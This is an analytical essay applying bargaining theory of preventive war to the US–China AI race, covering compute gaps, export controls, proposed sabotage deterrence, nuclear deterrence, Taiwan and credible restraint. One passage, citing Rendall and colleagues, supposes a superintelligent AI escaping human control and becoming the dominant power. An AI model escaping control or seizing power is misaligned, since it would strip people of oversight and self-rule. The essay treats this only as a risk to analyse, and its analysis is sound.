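War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a peaceful deal that both prefer. In 1995, James Fearon identified the commitment problem as one reason states sometimes fail to reach such a deal. A state that is gaining power cannot credibly promise not to use that power later. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several forms of this problem.

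Suppose that two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The winner of a war in the first period gets both prizes, and any war reduces the declining state's payoff by 0.1. That state would win with probability 0.7 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second. Its expected payoff from fighting in the first period is therefore 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.

Under peace, the declining state can get at most the whole prize in the first period, worth 1. In the second period, fighting would be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to it, so the rising state has no reason to offer more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to the declining state, less than attacking, so it attacks.

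Under a different deal, the rising state would give up the whole first prize and 0.35 of the second. The declining state would get 1.35 and the rising state 0.65, which is more than either could expect from war. But no court or world government can enforce the promised 0.35, and the declining state knows that once the second period arrives, the rising state can keep all but 0.1 of the prize.

| Chance of winning, now and later | Cost of war | Value of war now | Most that peace can give | Result |
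|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, then 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | War |
| 0.7, then 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Bargain |
| 0.7, then 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Bargain |
| 0.9, then 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | War |
| 0.65, then 0.35 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 | Bargain |

In the second row, the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 0.5, so it can still defend a reasonable share later and doesn't need to fight now. A period is how long one settlement lasts, so when power shifts more slowly, that chance drops less between settlements.

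The last two rows show that parity itself does not matter. The declining state's chance of winning falls by 0.3 in both. It fights in the first, although it would remain the stronger side, and keeps the peace in the second, although its rival overtakes it. When war does little damage, the declining state in this model attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than its present chance of losing. A state with a large lead may therefore have the most reason to stop a sudden shift, which is a problem for the claim that preponderance is safest.

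A longer future makes a bargain harder to reach. If the second row had a third period, with the chance of winning still at 0.5, the declining state would get 2.0 from war now and at most 1.9 from peace, so it would attack even though the shift was modest.

As the third row shows, a very high cost of war can restore a bargain, but on poor terms for the declining state. At a cost of 0.5, its threat to fight in the second period is not credible, so it may get nothing then. It still prefers peace, which is worth 1, to war now, which is worth 0.9. A moderate rise in cost to 0.3 would not be enough, because war now would be worth 1.1 and peace still only 1. For nuclear powers, this suggests that the fear of destruction could prevent a preventive war while leaving the declining state open to growing demands.

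### Why dominant states often let rivals rise

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it had the advantage, even though preventive wars by dominant powers should be common if decline gives them a strong motive to attack. Tammen and colleagues say that a dominant state holds back because a preventive war would break its own rules and could split its alliance. Levy finds this unconvincing because allies who are satisfied with the existing order should fear a new order more than a broken rule, and in a war against a nuclear power the diplomatic damage would be small compared with the physical damage.

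In the model, there are better reasons why a dominant state might not attack a rising rival. Most shifts between great powers are slow, and war may be too destructive to be worth fighting. The dominant state may also believe that its rival will be content with the existing order, or may need its forces for a more dangerous enemy, as Britain did when the United States overtook it.

The example also assumes that one war settles both periods, but Organski and Kugler found that defeated countries usually recovered within two decades. If war settles only the first period and the declining state faces the same poor odds in the second, war is worth 0.7 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7, against 1.1 for peace. The declining state then has no reason to fight, even with the large shift in the first row.

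Leaders considering a preventive war also have to rely on a forecast. The war is certain to bring losses now, while the decline it is meant to prevent may never happen. Russia's rivals had badly overrated it, as its weakness in the Crimean War showed, and a rival's growth can also slow without a war.

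## What does the theory tell us about the US–China race in AI?

Applying the theory first requires knowing how close China is to parity with the United States. China's total output is either well below or well above America's, depending on how one converts the currencies. China has far less computing power for AI than the United States.

### Is China near parity?

In 2025 China's GDP was a little under two-thirds of America's at market exchange rates, well short of the 80% line. Adjusted for China's lower prices, it was about a third larger than America's. An analyst who prefers the adjusted figure would say the dangerous period began more than a decade ago, while one who prefers market exchange rates would say it has not begun.

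The AI figures are more lopsided. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the United States about 75% of total AI supercomputer performance and China 15%, though foreign customers can rent many of these machines remotely. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips and models, estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow by about three-quarters by early 2028.

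| Measure | China compared with the United States |
|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2025 | Just under two-thirds |
| GDP adjusted for prices, 2025 | About a third larger |
| AI supercomputer performance, 2025 | 20% |
| Horinger against Colossus 2, 2026 | 7% |
| Best open-weight models against best closed models, 2026 | About four months behind |

The last row is only a rough guide to how the two countries compare. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, while the best closed models are American. Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

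The
share of the leader's power that a lag in months represents depends on how fast capability grows. If the capability that matters doubles every year, a country four months behind has 79% of what the leader has, just under the 80% line for parity. If it doubles every four months, the same lag leaves the country with 50%. So if progress sped up, China could stay four months behind and still move away from parity.

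Catching up in chips is harder than catching up in models. Epoch AI expects Huawei to narrow its gap with Nvidia in high-bandwidth memory, a component that limits how many AI chips Huawei can make, from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

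### How AI could change the rate of catching up

Today's AI measures matter to the theory mainly because they could affect future growth. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint posted with the American Political Science Association in August, argues that scholars have wrongly treated AI as a single capability or industry. AI affects population, output and political capacity, the three parts of the theory's measure of power.

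Population is normally the slowest of the three to change, but AI agents may be able to substitute for workers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a large collection of capable AI agents rivals a skilled workforce, so a country's power will depend on how good its AI is and how many chips it has to run it on. If so, a country could in effect add workers as fast as it could install chips.

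How much of this turns into national power could depend on political capacity. The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he suggests that AGI's largest military effects may come from making arms production far more efficient. He thinks success in doing this will probably depend more on a country's society and government than on the AI.

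Small differences in growth matter a lot over a decade or two. Suppose a challenger's output starts at 65% of the leader's, which is roughly China's position at market exchange rates.

| Challenger's growth | Leader's growth | Reaches 80% after | Overtakes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 11 years | 22 years |
| 4% | 5% | Never (falls to 59% in 10 years) | Never |
| 7% | 5% | 11 years | 23 years |
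| 8% | 4% | 6 years | 11 years |

In the second row, AI helps only the leader, and the transition never happens. In the third, it adds three percentage points to both countries' growth, which leaves the timing of the transition almost unchanged. In the fourth, the challenger puts AI to use faster than the leader. A country can do this even with weaker models, because much of the gain comes from spreading the technology through the economy.

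American export controls on advanced chips are an attempt to keep China from reaching parity with the United States. They also give China a clear example of an international order that denies it what it thinks it is due. The controls therefore make one of the theory's two conditions for war, parity, less likely and the other, dissatisfaction, more likely. Theorists have no agreed way to weigh these effects against each other.

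### A breakthrough by the leader

Organski's challengers rose by industrialising after the leader had done so. In AI, however, the dominant power, the United States, is ahead in the new technology, and a breakthrough could restore its large advantage in power. The extreme case is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks. Some writers think it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the owner could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position.

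A power transition theorist would expect a breakthrough that left the challenger far behind to bring peace, because the challenger would give way. A theorist of preventive war would expect the trailing state to be most tempted to attack when it saw the breakthrough coming. Both could be right, because the first prediction is about the period after the breakthrough and the second is about the months or years before it. Organski had little reason to study that earlier period, because the shifts in power he knew took decades.

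The longer the trailing state expects its rival's advantage to last, the more tempted it would be to attack. In the earlier bargaining model, with a prize worth 1 in each period, suppose the trailing state would win a war with probability 0.4 today but only 0.05 after its rival's breakthrough, and that war costs it 0.1. Over two periods, war now is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.7 to the trailing state, so its rival can prevent war by offering it the whole first-period prize, worth 1. Over three periods, war now is worth 1.1 and peace still at most 1, so the trailing state attacks. Raising the cost of war to 0.5 would prevent an attack over three periods but not over four. A decisive strategic advantage is dangerous in this model because it is supposed to be permanent.

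### Would either side attack?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the trailing state would sabotage its rival's superintelligence project, covertly if possible and openly if necessary. They reason that the rival might lose control of the AI, or might keep control and dominate everyone else, and that either would threaten the trailing state's survival. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and say that it already exists and should deter any bid for dominance.

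Their historical precedents are weak support. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, even though in both cases everyone knew the weapon was real.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy breaks the argument into three steps and roughly estimates the probability of each. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage and, if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. These estimates are one analyst's guesses, and most of the sabotage he considers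 likely falls well short of war.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the same logic to argue against Americans who want to race. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But if the Chinese government understood this, it would see an American project as a threat to its existence. The United States could race safely only if China failed to grasp the stakes, did not know about the project, or believed that China could win the race. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint, and would race only if they expected the other to. Their argument works against anyone who accepts the assumptions behind the case for racing. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would be decisive has less reason both to fear war and to race.

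Researchers at the think tank RAND reach a calmer conclusion. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings but makes the comparison about "preventive attacks", a broader category than war. According to the paper's list of factors, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the risk depends on the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, the losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

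The bargaining model gives one reason a monopolist might be more likely to attack than its rival. Suppose a state with AGI would win a war with probability 0.95 now but only 0.6 once its rival catches up, and war again costs 0.1. Over just two periods, war is worth 1.8 to the leading state and peace is worth at most 1.5, so it would attack. The trailing state in the earlier example would fight only over a larger number of periods, because it would probably lose.

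In an AI race, too, a large lead gives a state more reason to attack, but the closest precedent is reassuring because the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly.

### Would a decisive advantage be possible against nuclear weapons?

Both arguments for attack are much weaker if AI cannot overcome an opponent's nuclear arsenal. Fearon thinks it cannot, at least against a state that carefully protects its forces. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in a disarming strike, and the attacker could not test them together beforehand. The other side could keep adding decoys, protected communications and new means of delivery. To get around every countermeasure, an AI would need something like mind control, and nuclear weapons would then no longer be the main worry.

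Fearon's argument also weakens power transition theory. He compares war between great powers before 1945 to wrestling, in which size and strength decide the result, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side more willing to risk disaster wins. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it very hard to invade. If economic size matters so little, neither an AI-driven boom in the United States nor a Chinese overtaking would let one country dictate to the other. This is a good reason to doubt that either country would start a war for survival. The argument applies less well to disputes over places that one side values less than its own cities.

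In *Understanding change in times of crises* (2026), He, Wivel and colleagues, including the international relations scholar T.V. Paul, extend this optimism to the whole US–China transition. They regard American relative decline as inevitable, but expect nuclear deterrence and military technologies that favour defence to prevent a major war between the two countries. They say this could change if one power had a monopoly on a foolproof offensive weapon, but think that unlikely soon because advanced technology spreads so quickly. The four-month lag between open and closed models supports their view of how fast technology spreads. The gap in chips is evidence against it, and it matters because a country that copies a model still needs chips to run it at scale.

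Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that deterrence would hold. They think a government that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, though they find it hard to imagine either country going to war over apparently harmless research. They also point out that a race might leave no country dominant, because a superintelligent AI that escaped human control could become the dominant power instead.

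### What leaders can see, and what they believe

A government can count a rival's factories and missiles more easily than it can judge a rival's AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that the two sides may reach different conclusions about who is ahead, and that each may enter a war expecting to win. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, thinks the main danger is a long period of this uncertainty, and that a faster and more open race could therefore be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Kreps's remedy also depends on openness, which a close race is likely to reduce.

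Karl Mueller's chapter argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than AI's actual progress. A government that fears a disarming strike may act on that fear even if such a strike is unrealistic. But he also describes beliefs that would keep China from attacking. Its leaders may be content to let American companies reach AGI first, copy what they can, and expect to put it to better use. Sabotage would undermine that plan. China's leaders may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

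In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking fit this picture. He says that Chinese experts do not believe China is approaching a moment of profound disadvantage, and that they consider the spread and use of AI as important as the strength of the best models. He expects progress to come in many small, uneven steps, which would give neither side an obvious moment to strike. Steve Chan's worry about self-fulfilling ideas also applies, since American talk of winning a final race could persuade Chinese leaders that a moment of profound disadvantage is coming.

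### Taiwan

Taiwan could draw the two countries into war even if neither government believed in superintelligence. China claimed the island long before the AI race, and Sample argued that territorial disputes create the strongest dissatisfaction between two states. Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. American AI companies depend heavily on these chips, while export controls have already forced China to rely more on its own. A war there could therefore narrow the American lead in AI without an attack on the American mainland. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

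Nuclear deterrence is also less reassuring in this case. Fearon accepts that the first state to use AGI on the battlefield might seize territory that matters less to its nuclear-armed opponent, and gives a Chinese attack on Taiwan as an example of where AGI could help. He guesses that AGI would favour defenders overall, because attackers expose themselves when they cross open ground. He and his colleagues do not rule out a large war over Taiwan, but they doubt it would become a major war between China and the United States.

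### Could the United States promise restraint?

Mazarr thinks MAIM misunderstands the Cold War, because nuclear peace rested on each side's inability to win by striking first, while MAIM would have both sides constantly prepared to strike. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, and that sabotaging a bid for dominance would be self-defence. Their reply may hold for covert interference, but it doesn't answer Mazarr's objection that no one could say when the danger had become great enough to justify an open attack.

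Mazarr proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and also proposes making those projects and society at large harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also prioritizes resilience over winning or slowing the race.

These proposals would make an attack less useful but would not remove China's fear of what the United States might do after a breakthrough. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival. This is the commitment problem again, but now the dominant state is the one that cannot bind itself. The United States could stake its reputation on a public promise, but a decisive advantage might be worth far more than that reputation, and American voters might not punish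 a broken promise to a rival. The officials who made the promise might also leave office or change their minds. Among other measures, Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how American AI models behave.

They are more hopeful when they drop the assumption that China is certain of the threat. To fear destruction, Chinese leaders would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that it would use it against them. If they gave each of these an even chance, assuming the ones before it, they would put the danger at one in eight. An imperfect promise that halved their estimate of the chance that the United States would use its advantage against them would lower that to one in sixteen. The promise would only have to hold until China caught up or gained some other advantage.
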